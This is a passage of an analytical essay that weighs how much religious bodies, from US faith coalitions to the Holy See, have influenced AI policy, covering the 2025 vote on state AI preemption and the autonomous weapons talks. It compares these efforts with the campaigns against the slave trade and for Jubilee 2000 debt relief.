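On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that technology leaders wanted to avoid a patchwork of state requirements, and cites an estimate that the ban would have blocked at least 200 laws.

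A coalition of faith leaders, Logos & Sofia (2025), wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 23 June. The signers included an imam at Duke University, the presidents of two evangelical associations and the directors of a Latter-day Saint women's group. Their main argument, more constitutional than theological, was that states are closer to the people and can try out policies that the whole country may later adopt. They also objected to a plan to withhold broadband money from states that kept regulating AI.

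Eight days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, as Project Liberty's *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws* (2025) reports. By then senators were considering a five-year version. The faith leaders' letter passes the tests of timing and match, since the Senate did what they asked soon afterward.

But many others had asked for the same thing. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 civil and human rights organisations, sent senators a letter with over 50 signatures. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* begins with the National Conference of State Legislatures, whose members would have lost their own powers. Both Trump and Harris voters were also more likely to oppose the ban than support it, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned against it.

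A second religious letter roughly shows how much the faith leaders could achieve without these allies. More than 40 senior religious figures, including Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington, asked the Senate to reject the whole bill, The Christian Post reported. They objected to the AI provision and to the bill's effects on immigrant families and programmes for the poor. Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition signed both letters. The Senate dropped the AI provision but passed the bill, which included money for a border wall and thousands of new Border Patrol agents.

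The comparison isn't perfect, because getting senators to abandon a president's most important bill is much harder than getting them to delete one part of it. Still, the senators gave way only on the issue where state legislators, civil rights groups and many Republican voters agreed with the clergy.

Religious leaders probably helped most by making it easier for conservatives to oppose the technology industry. Two days after Logos & Sofia sent their letter, the Tech Oversight Project quoted it in a list of the ban's opponents, next to a conservative family policy institute. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, celebrated the result as a victory for "Children, Creators, and Conservatives" in her office's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025). Churches could speak for children and conservatives more easily than a civil rights coalition could.

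Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. The interfaith letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published on 24 November, with 43 signatories, also opposed this attempt. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, attributes the letter to a different coalition, Word & Wisdom. States were still pursuing their own AI legislation in September 2026, as Christian noted.

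The Senate vote therefore reached the third level of change, formal policy, but only in that it stopped a new policy. Religious groups deserve a small share of the credit. The vote was also only indirectly about frontier AI. Logos & Sofia wanted laws to protect children online, stop people from making sexual images of others without consent, and defend workers against unfair decisions by algorithms. They did not ask for limits on how companies build or release their most capable models. But by preserving states' power to regulate deepfakes, the vote also preserved their power to regulate frontier developers.

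### What Catholics have asked Congress for

The American Catholic bishops addressed more subjects in their own 2025 letter to Congress. The USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* lists them as family life, labour, healthcare, education, politics, warfare, energy and the environment. Jersey Catholic's *AI FUTURESCAPE* reports that the bishops wanted limits on autonomous weapons and warned about the misuse of AI to screen people for jobs, loans and immigration. They called their recommendations an "initial reflection".

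Most of these requests concern how AI is used. A rule on use governs what an employer or a chatbot company may do with a model, and legislators can often adapt it from existing law on discrimination or child protection. A rule on frontier development would apply earlier, for example by requiring a company to let outsiders test a model before release, or by allowing a government to delay the release. Such a rule could set a leading company back by months, and opponents can argue that it would help China.

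Pope Leo asked for both kinds of rule in *Magnifica Humanitas*, but the first kind seems to have attracted more attention in Washington. A month after the document was published, Flores (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* that Catholic policy experts saw it entering discussions in Congress and state legislatures, on subjects such as online child protection and labour regulation. Those experts included an official of the bishops' conference, which lobbies on these subjects and has an interest in showing that legislators listen.

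The Church has worked to bring the encyclical to legislators' attention. Three theologians explained it at the Capitol on 17 June, according to Boston College's *Congressional briefing on 'Magnifica Humanitas'*. Chris Kellerman, a priest who runs the Jesuits' federal advocacy office, wrote Congress a guide to the policies Leo suggested, so members would not have to read the whole encyclical. He told *America*, a Jesuit magazine, that he sensed a "real hunger" for moral guidance among lawmakers who are not experts on AI.

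The guide could be more useful than the encyclical for judging influence if it contains a specific proposal of the Jesuits' own that a senator later puts in a bill.

So far the public evidence is mostly of attention and praise. Vice President JD Vance and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, commented on the encyclical in the week it appeared (Scanlon, *Washington Roundup*). By September a congressman from Silicon Valley and Bill Gates had endorsed it (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, published in Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, describes a dinner at which Leo's ambassador to the United States spoke about the encyclical and prayed over the meal. The dinner may lead to useful relationships, but it is not evidence that any policy has changed.

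In May 2025, Vance said that the Catholic Church could give moral leadership on AI that Washington could not, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026). This apparent deference also lets the government leave the moral questions to Rome while it makes policy on other grounds. A year later, the prevailing view in the White House still favoured light regulation.

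The encyclical has probably had some effect on the agenda in Congress, because members and their staff took notice of it. But American bishops were already lobbying on AI before Leo wrote it, as The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026) points out. Concern about child safety had also already helped to defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. No official is known to have changed position on frontier AI because of the encyclical.

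### Agreement from Brussels

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law, was even more enthusiastic. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in June 2026, "We could not agree more with the vision of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV," and agreed that AI needs a robust legal framework. *EU Says Pope Leo's AI Vision Mirrors Europe's Own Rules* (Camara, 2026) reports that the Commission saw in the encyclical principles already present in the EU's approach to technology.

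The encyclical could not have influenced the original AI Act, which the EU adopted two years earlier. Parliament's later actions do not suggest influence either, since it voted to postpone some of the Act's obligations within weeks of Leo's request for strong law and independent oversight.

The delay is not necessarily a retreat, since companies may need time to prepare and a law protects no one if nobody can follow it yet. But the Commission's praise required no sacrifice or commitment. Regnier used the pope's authority to support a law that the EU had already made, and he could do so without saying whether Leo would approve of the delay.

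Religious pressure on governments most often fails when officials, without rejecting a religious text, quote only the parts that support their plans. The Church can then mistake the quotation for a success. An outsider can usually detect this by asking whether the official has agreed to do anything that was not already planned. For example, *Magnifica Humanitas* would have a much better claim to have influenced the law if a member of the European Parliament had used it to win an earlier deadline for some of the postponed obligations.

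### Pope Francis at the G7

In June 2024, Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, gave Pope Francis direct access to heads of government by inviting him to the annual summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. He was the first pope to attend since the summits began in 1975, and his speech opened the leaders' discussion of AI, according to the G7 Research Group.

Francis said that politicians were responsible for creating the conditions for AI to serve humanity, as Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024) reports. He also asked the G7 leaders for something concrete, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision.

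The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address a G7 summit* (2024), an Associated Press report, said the summit's final statement "largely reflected" Francis's concerns. The leaders promised to keep AI "human-centered" and acknowledged that it could replace workers and that courts might use algorithms to predict who will reoffend. In the communiqué, which the Council of the EU's *G7 Leaders’ Communiqué* summarises, they thanked Francis for his contribution.

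In their statement, the governments recognised a need for "a framework for responsible development and use" of military AI and encouraged states to obey international law. This was consistent with Francis's general remarks, but they did not promise to ban any weapon, so a government could follow the statement and still build the machines he wanted to prohibit.

Even the general match owes a lot to earlier work. Japan had started a G7 process on rules for AI developers the year before, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safeguards, and the EU had written its AI Act. The Associated Press described Francis as in some ways "preaching to the converted". Diplomats usually negotiate most of a summit's statement before the leaders arrive. They knew Francis was coming and may have adjusted the text in advance, but confirming this would require the earlier drafts.

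John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group, compared Francis's visit to the G7 summit in Italy with the 2005 summit at Gleneagles in Scotland, where celebrity led to action. More than a million people attended a concert before the Gleneagles summit to demand help for Africa, and the leaders there agreed to cancel $40 billion that 18 of the poorest countries owed to international lenders. Francis brought fame and moral authority, but no comparable movement was pressing the leaders to act on AI, and his visit at most changed what they said.

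### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Holy See has worked much longer on autonomous weapons than on any other question about AI. Its main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The Holy See's representative in Geneva raised the subject at the members' annual meeting in November 2013 (Tomasi, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, 2013). He spoke again at a meeting of experts in May 2014 and noted that the meeting's mandate was only to discuss the weapons (Vatican Radio, *Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014). By April 2015, Vatican Radio reported, he thought it would be wise to prohibit lethal robots that humans cannot effectively control.

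The Holy See was therefore early and consistent. But members of the convention decide by consensus, so any one member can stop an agreement. In December 2021, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked progress towards binding rules at the convention's review conference, according to The Japan Times (2021). A Vatican diplomat had already expressed disappointment with the preparatory talks (Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021)).

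The next review conference, in November 2026, looked more promising. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set that year as the deadline for starting negotiations, and the Holy See (2025) strongly supported him. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from a draft that government experts had been preparing, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said so (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). On 4 September, the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but did not decide whether it should be binding, their chairman told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting.

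The major military powers were less willing. When the Holy See renewed its call for a moratorium in February, the United States was speeding up its military use of AI and its development of autonomous weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

On 30 October, Leo urged the governments directly to move towards a ban. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) sets his appeal beside one that Guterres and the president of the Red Cross made in August. They warned that the world was close to letting machines autonomously target people, and called this a "moral red line". So the secular officials were already making the moral case, and they had first called for specific prohibitions and restrictions three years earlier.

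At the conference the Holy See submitted a working paper. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) and Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describe its proposals:

- States should stop developing and using lethal autonomous weapons while they negotiate.
- A binding treaty should prohibit those that target people or that are likely to kill or injure people by accident, and regulate the rest.
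- A new international organisation for AI, which the Holy See first proposed in 2021, should supervise the development of such systems.

The Holy See's main argument in the paper is that applying the principles of discrimination and proportionality takes virtues that only human beings have, so nobody can pass that judgement to an algorithm. The Holy See also warns that the algorithms of opposing armies could react to each other in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict faster than anyone could stop it.

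Some Catholics disagree about where this leads. *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) describes a conflict between the author's faith and his profession, and argues for responsible use. A supporter of this view could point out that frightened soldiers also kill civilians, and that a machine might make fewer mistakes. Even if that were true, the Holy See's argument about virtue would still hold, because a machine with a good record still cannot answer for a death. But better engineering might remove the danger of escalation that the Holy See also warns about.

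The conference ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Members would instead "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the negotiations and that activists also accused the United States of opposing stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could also see it as falling short.

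The Holy See can fairly claim to have helped keep autonomous weapons on the agenda for thirteen years, though its contribution is hard to separate from those of the Red Cross, the United Nations, a large secular campaign and the governments that wanted a treaty. Human Rights Watch used the encyclical in its campaign, which suggests that campaigners thought the pope's support would help them. But states did not adopt a moratorium or create an organisation for AI, the two proposals whose adoption would most clearly have shown the Holy See's influence.

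The campaign for a nuclear ban avoided this problem by moving to meetings where no state had a veto. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, but Russia and the United States would probably stay away. The land mine treaty, which encouraged the nuclear campaigners, has also weakened. In October 2025 the Holy See's delegation expressed grave concern that countries were withdrawing from it.

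### Who first called for a slowdown

Leo's wish for a politics that could slow AI down seemed to gain powerful supporters within four months. Christian reported that by late September 2026, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and Clark, had asked the US government in a signed statement to support an international effort to pace the automated development of frontier AI.

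Christian's article presents the Church as already helping to shape the discussion. It quotes two Catholic specialists. Brian Patrick Green belongs to a Vatican working group on AI ethics and had reviewed Claude's constitution for Anthropic. Matthew Harvey Sanders runs a company that makes an AI service trained on Church teaching. Both know the subject well and have reasons to think the Church matters in it.

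The dates allow a modest version of the claim:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Musk signed it.
- May 2026: Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*.
- September 2026: the heads of several leading developers were calling for a slowdown.

The encyclical cannot have started a debate that was already more than three years old. It could have encouraged the executives who spoke after May, and Anthropic's long conversations with clergy are one way that could have happened. But Altman and Musk took a similar position with much less known contact with the Church, so anyone who credits Leo with Amodei's change of emphasis would also have to explain theirs.

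Green offered a simpler explanation. He said that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgement. If he is right, the executives were worried by what they saw in their own models and Catholic experts then endorsed their warning, so the influence ran mainly from the laboratories to the Church.

The Church may still have made the idea of slowing down more respectable among people who distrust technology companies. Some of them will suspect that a developer who asks for a slowdown wants to hold back its rivals, but a pope does not compete with AI developers. The Church's support would then have changed how people discuss AI, and perhaps the agenda, but so far this change has not reached the government that the employees were addressing. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in."

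## What made moral pressure work, and whether AI meets those conditions

Dutch churches helped delay a NATO missile plan for six years, while a much larger American movement could not win a nuclear freeze. Political scientists have several explanations for why some moral campaigns succeed and others fail. Two non-nuclear campaigns, against the slave trade and for cancelling poor countries' debts, help test these explanations before anyone applies them to frontier AI.

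### Four explanations and their predictions

Busby (2007) argues in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* that governments readily accept a moral demand when it requires little sacrifice and fits what their people already value. If the sacrifice is large, the result depends on gatekeepers, who may accept it if they think the values at stake matter enough. A country with many gatekeepers is harder to persuade because campaigners need an argument for each one. On this view, churches should be able to get an AI company to label its images but will struggle to get it to delay a model, unless they can persuade the few people who control the company.

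Grzymala-Busse (2016), in *Weapons of the Meek*, expects less from public campaigns. She scores churches in 28 mainly Christian democracies from 0 to 10 for their influence on abortion, divorce, education, same-sex marriage and stem cell research. Ireland scored 8 and Italy 4, although more than 90 per cent of people in each country call themselves Catholic. She argues that the Irish church did better because it had direct access to policymaking, for example through its control of schools and welfare services.

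Such influence attracts little attention, which helps churches because most people in every country Grzymala-Busse studied want them to stay out of politics. But a government shares power with a church only when it needs the church's help to survive, and only a church that people see as representing the whole nation can give that help. If she is right, private meetings with ministers and founders matter more than polls, but few of them have a strong reason to give way. The United States fits her theory poorly, because its churches scored 7 though none can claim to represent the nation. She suggests that churches in religiously mixed countries rely more on alliances with political parties.

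Monica Duffy Toft, Daniel Philpott and Timothy Samuel Shah argue in *God's Century* (2011) that how a religious body uses its influence depends on its independence from the state and its political theology, meaning its ideas about political authority and justice. Philpott had already proposed the same two factors in *Explaining the Political Ambivalence of Religion* (2007). These factors explain fairly well why the Russian Orthodox Church blesses nuclear missiles and the Holy See condemns them, but they are less useful for predicting whether a government will listen. Schroeder (2012) reviewed *God's Century* favourably but thought its categories showed general trends and were too broad for understanding particular cases.

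In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) studied Britain's campaign against the slave trade because it was the most expensive moral policy of its kind in modern history. They conclude that people accept heavy costs mainly when they believe they are also reforming their own society. Such people are seldom a majority, so they need a larger party that wants their support. This suggests a religious movement could win costly limits on AI only if its members came to believe AI was corrupting their own society, and if politicians who did not share their beliefs needed their votes or their good reputation.

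### The slave trade

Britain had more to lose from ending the slave trade than any other country. British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar with slave labour. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 anyway, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop.

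Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05 per cent. Most of the rest was business Britain gave up and the higher price its people paid for sugar. The losses Kaufmann and Pape list add up to 1.95 per cent, so their total is approximate. By comparison, rich countries' aid with no commercial strings averaged 0.23 per cent between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mainly from disease.

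Most of the activists were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. They feared that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They also connected slavery with the privileges of the aristocracy and of the Church of England, which owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Attacking slavery was therefore a way to reform England, which helps explain why they would pay so much to end slavery.

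In 1807 few Dissenters could vote, and only about thirty members of the House of Commons firmly opposed the slave trade out of religious conviction, so the Dissenters did not hold the balance of power. But they could show how popular their cause was. In 1791 and 1792 campaigners had sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of adult men. Fear of the French Revolution then delayed every kind of reform for more than a decade. By 1806 that fear had eased and a friendlier government was in office. Conservatives who wanted to look responsive found abolition easier to accept than extending the vote. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll", in which a party adopts the activists' cause for the credit it brings, although the activists agree on little else and cannot promise their votes on other matters.

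Dissenters gained electoral power later, when Parliament widened the franchise in 1832. They then made up about 21 per cent of voters, while the gap between the main parties was between 4 and 16 per cent of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857. In 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in Britain's colonies and paid their owners £20 million, about 5 per cent of a year's national output according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The article also cites the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology was the main reason members of Parliament voted to keep the naval patrols going. The patrols, a policy that churches had helped to create, freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. The trade fell sharply only after a Brazilian law of 1850, which Brazil passed after British warships had entered its harbours and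 burned slave ships.

*Henry Dundas* (Mullen, 2021) notes that historians also explain abolition by economic forces and by the resistance of the enslaved. The sugar colonies' industry was still growing in 1805, which counts against one economic explanation, that the colonies were already declining. Resistance is a more plausible explanation, especially for the decision of 1833. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public and gave the Dissenters a grievance of their own.

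### Jubilee 2000

The debt campaign wanted something much cheaper. Jubilee 2000 called on rich governments to cancel the unpayable debts of the poorest countries by the end of 2000. It began formally in Britain in April 1996 and took its name from the Book of Leviticus, in which God tells the Israelites to forgive debts and free slaves every fifty years. The campaign had collected 17 million signatures by 1999, according to *America*. Its supporters included Pope John Paul II, African Catholic bishops, and American Episcopalians, Lutherans, Mennonites and a large association of synagogues, according to *Historic Victories, New Challenges*. In June 1999 the G7 governments promised about $27 billion in new debt relief.

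The Catholic magazine Commonweal pointed out that much of this money would never be repaid. Busby also found that governments' positions partly followed their interests. Britain and Canada, which were owed the least, led the way, while France and Japan, which were owed the most, held back. But interests do not explain why governments acted in 1999. They had agreed on a smaller scheme in 1996 and were in no hurry to expand it.

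The United States had claims worth only 0.08 per cent of its annual output, but Congress, which disliked foreign aid, still had to approve the money. American campaigners drew only 6,000 people to their national rally in April 2000, so they could not rely on numbers. They concentrated on gatekeepers and chose arguments to suit each one. Larry Summers, the Treasury secretary, agreed that writing off bad loans was sound finance. Spencer Bachus, a very conservative congressman from Alabama, called debt relief a fitting way to mark two thousand years since the birth of Christ. Senator Jesse Helms, a well-known opponent of foreign aid, came round after the singer Bono talked to him about the Bible, though Christian conservatives had already spoken to him.

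In July 2000 the House voted by 216 to 211 to increase the funding. Twenty-six Republicans voted in favour, several of them religious conservatives, and the increase would have failed if three of them had switched sides. Congress approved $435 million that October. In Christianity Today's *Jubilee 2000* (2000), Bread for the World, a Christian anti-hunger group, gave churches and individuals much of the credit, but the group had been part of the campaign. Sonny Callahan, the congressman who held up the money, provides better evidence because he had no reason to flatter his opponents. He told Busby that he had incurred "the wrath of the church community worldwide".

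The biblical message did not work everywhere. In surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, about 83 per cent of Americans described themselves as religious, but only 26 per cent of Japanese did. In Japan, campaigners and other governments instead presented debt relief as a test of whether the country was a responsible member of the international community, and the finance ministry eventually gave in. This suggests that it matters whether a message suits its audience, and that the message need not be religious.

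Busby developed his theory from Jubilee 2000, and Kaufmann and Pape developed theirs from the slave trade, so it is fairer to test each theory on the other case. Busby's theory allows for a costly success if gatekeepers care enough, but it gives less reason to expect Britain to keep paying for sixty years. Kaufmann and Pape's theory fits Jubilee 2000 well, because the campaign drew support from both American parties and, since it benefited only foreigners, succeeded at a low cost. Grzymala-Busse's theory fits the slave trade less well. The bishops of the established Church sat in Parliament, but the campaign's main strength came from Dissenters, who had almost no access and relied on petitions and later on votes.

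### Six campaigns compared

The table compares these two campaigns with the four nuclear cases. "Independence" means freedom from control by the government that campaigners were trying to influence.

| Case and result | Specific demand | Local network | Access to gatekeepers | Cost to the target | Independence | Religious unity | Secular allies | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
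| Slave trade: ban, then costly enforcement | Yes | Strong | Yes, plus many voters after 1832 | Very high | Dissenters yes, established Church no | Low | Yes | 20 years to the first ban |
| Jubilee 2000: more debt relief | Yes | Strong in Britain, small in the US | Yes | Low | Yes | High | Yes | Under 5 years, with a deadline |
| Test ban: partial treaty | Yes, from secular groups | Mostly secular | Yes, through one messenger | Modest | Yes | Low | Yes | About 6 years |
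| Dutch missiles: six-year delay | Yes | Strong | Yes, in the governing party | Moderate | Yes | Fairly high | Yes | About 8 years |
| US freeze: earlier talks, no freeze | Yes | Strong | Officials listened, but the president was opposed | High | Yes | Low | Yes | A few years |
| TPNW: treaty, no warheads removed | Yes | Wide, but not in every nuclear state | Only in states without the weapons | Little for members, very high for nuclear powers | Yes | Low | Yes | 7 years to the treaty, 9 since |

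Every campaign had a specific demand, secular allies and at least some independent religious supporters. These conditions may be necessary, but they cannot explain why debt relief succeeded and the freeze failed. The freeze failed even though it had a strong local network. Religious unity probably helps, but the campaign against the slave trade succeeded without it.

The cases where moral pressure worked differ most clearly from those where it failed in how much governments were asked to give up and whether campaigners had access to the people who decided. The campaigns for debt relief and a test ban asked for fairly little, and someone with a good argument reached the people who could grant it. The freeze and the TPNW would have required nuclear powers to give up a great deal, and campaigners had no hold over their leaders. The slave trade and Dutch missile campaigns also asked for substantial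 sacrifices, but politicians needed the goodwill of religious voters or of members of parliament who listened to churches.

This result is tentative. The table has six cases, but eight conditions allow 256 combinations even if each can only be present or absent. All six cases are famous, so the table leaves out any forgotten campaigns that met every condition and still failed. It is also easy to decide after a campaign succeeds that its gatekeepers must have been open to persuasion. It is better to ask beforehand what a gatekeeper needs, which in the Dutch case anyone could have answered in 1979 by counting the governing coalition's votes.

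### How frontier AI compares

In some practical respects, AI is more like the slave trade than like nuclear weapons, to which Leo compared it. Private merchants ran the slave trade, ordinary people enjoyed its products, and traders could escape one country's rules by sailing under another's flag. The comparison is only about how hard each business is to control, not how wrong it is.

Religious bodies have made many demands about frontier AI, but none has become as familiar as the Dutch slogan about removing nuclear weapons. Ahern advised Catholics who wanted nuclear disarmament to focus on clearly achievable goals, such as renewing a particular treaty. For AI, a similar goal might be to let outside experts test every leading model before release. A church could explain that in a sentence, and anyone could check whether a government had required it.

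Local networks exist, but churches have hardly used them for this purpose. Love counts more than 1,400 universities and 230,000 schools and other educational institutions in the Catholic network that Leo leads. But Ahern cites a survey in which only 30 per cent of American Catholics looked mainly to their church for guidance on right and wrong, compared with 60 per cent of evangelicals. The American bishops also had thousands of parishes in 1983, but most priests never mentioned nuclear disarmament. British abolitionists, by contrast, had 1,300 local societies by 1831, which raised money, held lectures and questioned candidates.

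AI may offer churches better access to gatekeepers. Nuclear weapons belong to states, but a few founders control several of the leading AI companies and could change company policy almost alone. Some of them or their colleagues already talk to clergy. However, past cases suggest gatekeepers give way more readily when they need something. AI founders need money, chips, customers and skilled staff, and churches supply none of these directly. Churches may have the most influence through staff, because a company that cannot easily replace its researchers has to consider their consciences. Even then, a founder who agreed to slow down could not make rivals do the same. Only governments can do that, and in the United States a law has to satisfy many gatekeepers.

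How much companies and users must give up depends on what campaigners ask for. Labelling an AI-generated picture costs little, but a delay could make a company lose its lead and deprive users of something they value. Losing a model they use at work would affect people's daily lives more noticeably than the loss of a warhead. Britain's sugar duties show how much such sacrifices matter. To avoid buying sugar grown by slaves abroad, Parliament kept duties that cost consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Abolitionists brought down a government that tried to remove these duties in 1841. Five years later, the demand for cheap food prevailed, and slave exports from West Africa rose.

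The Catholic Church is fairly independent. Love points out that, unlike the companies, it does not sell AI and so can speak frankly. Religious bodies that depend on a government or a company for access have less freedom. Religious institutions have many secular allies, including state legislators, civil rights groups and employees of the frontier companies.

Time is probably the biggest obstacle. If a campaign as long as the Dutch one ended today, it would have begun in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A rule that took twenty years to win, as the first slave trade ban did, might apply to systems no longer in use. Jubilee 2000 shows that a campaign can work faster when it has a fixed deadline and an existing scheme to improve. AI has no natural deadline, though a scheduled vote or treaty conference can serve as one.

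AI agreements would be harder to verify than most of the nuclear agreements that churches supported. NATO could count Soviet missiles, and a nuclear test in the atmosphere is hard to hide. A company can train a model in a building that looks like any other data centre, and anyone with the finished files can copy them. The British navy had a similar difficulty with slavers, who changed flags to avoid a search. Britain therefore sought treaties that let it seize ships fitted out for slaving even with no captives aboard. Proposals to control AI chips also target equipment, because expensive hardware is easier to find than a model.

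### Christians who oppose regulation

The remaining condition, religious unity, is also missing. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, is a Christian who opposes AI regulation partly on religious grounds. Love reports that Thiel, in lectures near the Vatican, claimed that people who propose such regulation are the Antichrist, in Christian belief a great deceiver who opposes Christ. Thiel returned to the subject in closed-door talks in Nashville. He accused the pope and former president Barack Obama of taking advantage of AI's unpopularity and described regulation as a step towards a "one world government" (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*).

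This worry is reasonable even if one sets aside the Antichrist. A body that could stop AI development everywhere would be extremely powerful, and Leo has asked for international institutions with real oversight. But Leo also worries about concentrated power, and Love quotes his wish to free technology from "monopolistic control" and return it to the variety of human cultures. Leo and Thiel disagree mainly about whether companies or a world authority would be more dangerous.

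Thiel also argues that Leo's appeal could slow only the United States. *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope." Britain's experience after it gave up the slave trade gives this some support. It expected other countries to follow, and when they did not, its share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. But Thiel's argument applies to restraint by one country, and Leo wants a shared international framework. Soviet leaders were not guided by the pope either, but they signed the test ban because it suited them.

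Palantir sells AI to governments, so Thiel has a financial interest in light regulation, though that does not make his argument wrong. Evangelical leaders who want America to win the AI race matter more than Thiel, who has no congregation, because they can assure a president that many Christians are on his side, as their predecessors did for Reagan during the nuclear freeze campaign. Yet evangelicals joined other faith groups in defending state AI laws, so Christians who disagree about the race with China can apparently still agree on a narrow demand.

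### Whether interests explain everything

A sceptic could explain the cases in the same table by the interests of politicians and executives, with churches supplying only the rhetoric. On this view, Khrushchev and Kennedy wanted a test ban because it served their countries' interests. Van Agt delayed the missiles to save his coalition, creditors forgave debts they could not collect, and British conservatives accepted abolition to protect their own position. On AI, the Senate rejected a ban on state laws when state legislators and many Republican voters wanted it to, and companies signed a Vatican pledge that required almost nothing of them. Love mentions realist scholars of international relations who think religion plays no part in such decisions.

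Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best evidence that moral pressure can prevail over economic interests. Kaufmann and Pape looked for a hidden benefit to Britain and found none. The naval bases it acquired in West Africa were of almost no use except for suppressing the trade, and foreign competitors took over its markets. Kaufmann and Pape also considered whether the British had misjudged the cost, but opponents of abolition publicised it at every stage. In a 1789 petition against the trade, 769 Sheffield cutlers said they expected to lose exports to Africa.

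The sceptic's account of the other cases is also incomplete, because political interests partly depend on what people believe. Van Agt had to worry about his coalition because some Christian Democrats cared about nuclear weapons, and church campaigners had spent years encouraging them to. Callahan let the debt money through when he saw he would lose the vote, and churchgoers had helped build the majority against him. A successful religious campaign will nearly always leave a record of politicians acting out of self-interest, because one of the main ways it can work is by making a policy politically attractive.

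This reply shows that moral pressure can change what is in a politician's interest, but not that churches have done this for frontier AI. Kaufmann and Pape knew of only one clear case in which a country sacrificed so much for a moral cause abroad, and they warn against generalising from it. That case also depended for decades on Dissenters who were willing to base their votes on slavery. No religious group is yet known to choose its candidates by their position on frontier AI.
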